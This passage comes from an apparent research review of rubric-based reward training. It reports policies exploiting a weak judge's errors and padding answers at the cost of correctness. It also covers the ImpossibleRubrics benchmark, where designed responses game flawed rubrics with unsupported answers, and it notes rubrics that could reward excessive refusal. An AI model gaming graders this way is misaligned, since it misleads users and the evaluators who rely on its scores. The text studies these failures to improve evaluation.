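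With the weak judge, the policy increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. Among medical criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The types of mistake hardly changed, even though the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, at 33%, was crediting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A list of the judges' mistakes compiled early in training would therefore have stayed useful.

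The stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. The three reviewers compared the medical policy trained with that judge against the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

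The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding something. During training, the policy met more of the content criteria, but its success rate on the correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people find it much easier to list facts to include than to list all the ways a response might mislead. This is a good reason to add faults to rubrics, though the list will be incomplete.

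The evidence that leaving faults out of the rubrics caused the decline is only correlational. The researchers ran each training setting once, relied on models to judge quality, and didn't retrain with extra criteria against padding or false claims. Still, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores, which come from different rubrics and requests, fit the same explanation.

A penalty may not be enough, because a policy can offset it by adding more material that earns credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes ProRubric, which groups criteria into dimensions and gives each one a "failure clause" that names a failure, such as delaying urgent care. A dimension earns credit only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids the named failure. Extra content can't offset the failure within that dimension, but the policy can still make up for it in others.

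### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A rubric can also be faulty itself. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion from documents that can't support one, so an honest response has to explain the problem. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%". A response that gave this answer scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

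Each task has a hidden certificate that lists what an honest response must acknowledge and which claims it can't make. A model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes a response designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both this response and an honest one. If the designed response scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5 finds that it violates the certificate, the rubric counts as exploited.

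Across 150 tasks, this happened to 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks. This suggests that a rubric writer who knows the specific trap can block it, but the certificate also determines which responses count as violations, so the result is partly guaranteed by the setup.

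General warnings helped less than specific knowledge. When the researchers told rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence, exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons. Luck also mattered, because when Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that were exploited and some that weren't.

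The certificates themselves needed repair. One, for a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, rejected an unsupported "yes" but allowed a confident "no", although the evidence was insufficient for either. The researchers changed it to reject both. The original certificate had the same flaw as a numerical tolerance repaired on only one side. The benchmark also includes 48 answerable questions, because a rubric that rewarded every refusal would otherwise look excellent. The researchers didn't test the rubrics written with the warning on these questions, so some of those rubrics' improvement could come from excessive caution.

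The exploitation rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and responses, Qin and colleagues changed only the model that compared responses with the certificates, and the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Even with the forbidden claims listed in advance, the models disagreed about whether a response had made one. The researchers attacked finished rubrics and did not train a policy on them.

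### Whether a list of faults can define quality

Any requirement can be rewritten as a fault, so "recommends urgent imaging" becomes "fails to recommend urgent imaging". A complete list of faults would therefore define a good answer, and RLAC's objective defines a correct answer as one that violates no criterion. In practice, sampled failures mostly show what a response should not have said. To notice an omission, someone has to know what a good response contains, either from expertise or from seeing a better response. A failure list for open-ended work therefore still requires good answers, even if no single answer is the right one.

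A list of faults also can't rank two responses that avoid them all. Suppose two doctors answer the question about symptoms without error, but one explains more clearly which warning signs to watch for. A developer could call the other answer "less clear", but that is a comparison with no fixed pass mark. Avoiding false claims may be most of what a factual biography needs, but a policy could stop making every listed mistake and still write a dull essay or unhelpful advice.

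Faults can also conflict. Adding cautions can fix an incomplete response but make it too long, and removing them can do the reverse. The list doesn't determine which fault matters more, so someone still has to choose the weights, which may differ between requests. Mahmoud and colleagues propose reweighting criteria and adding targeted negative ones as next steps. A useful trial would take those negative criteria from the policy's worst high-scoring responses, compare them with an equal number of extra positive criteria, and have people judge the results without seeing either rubric.
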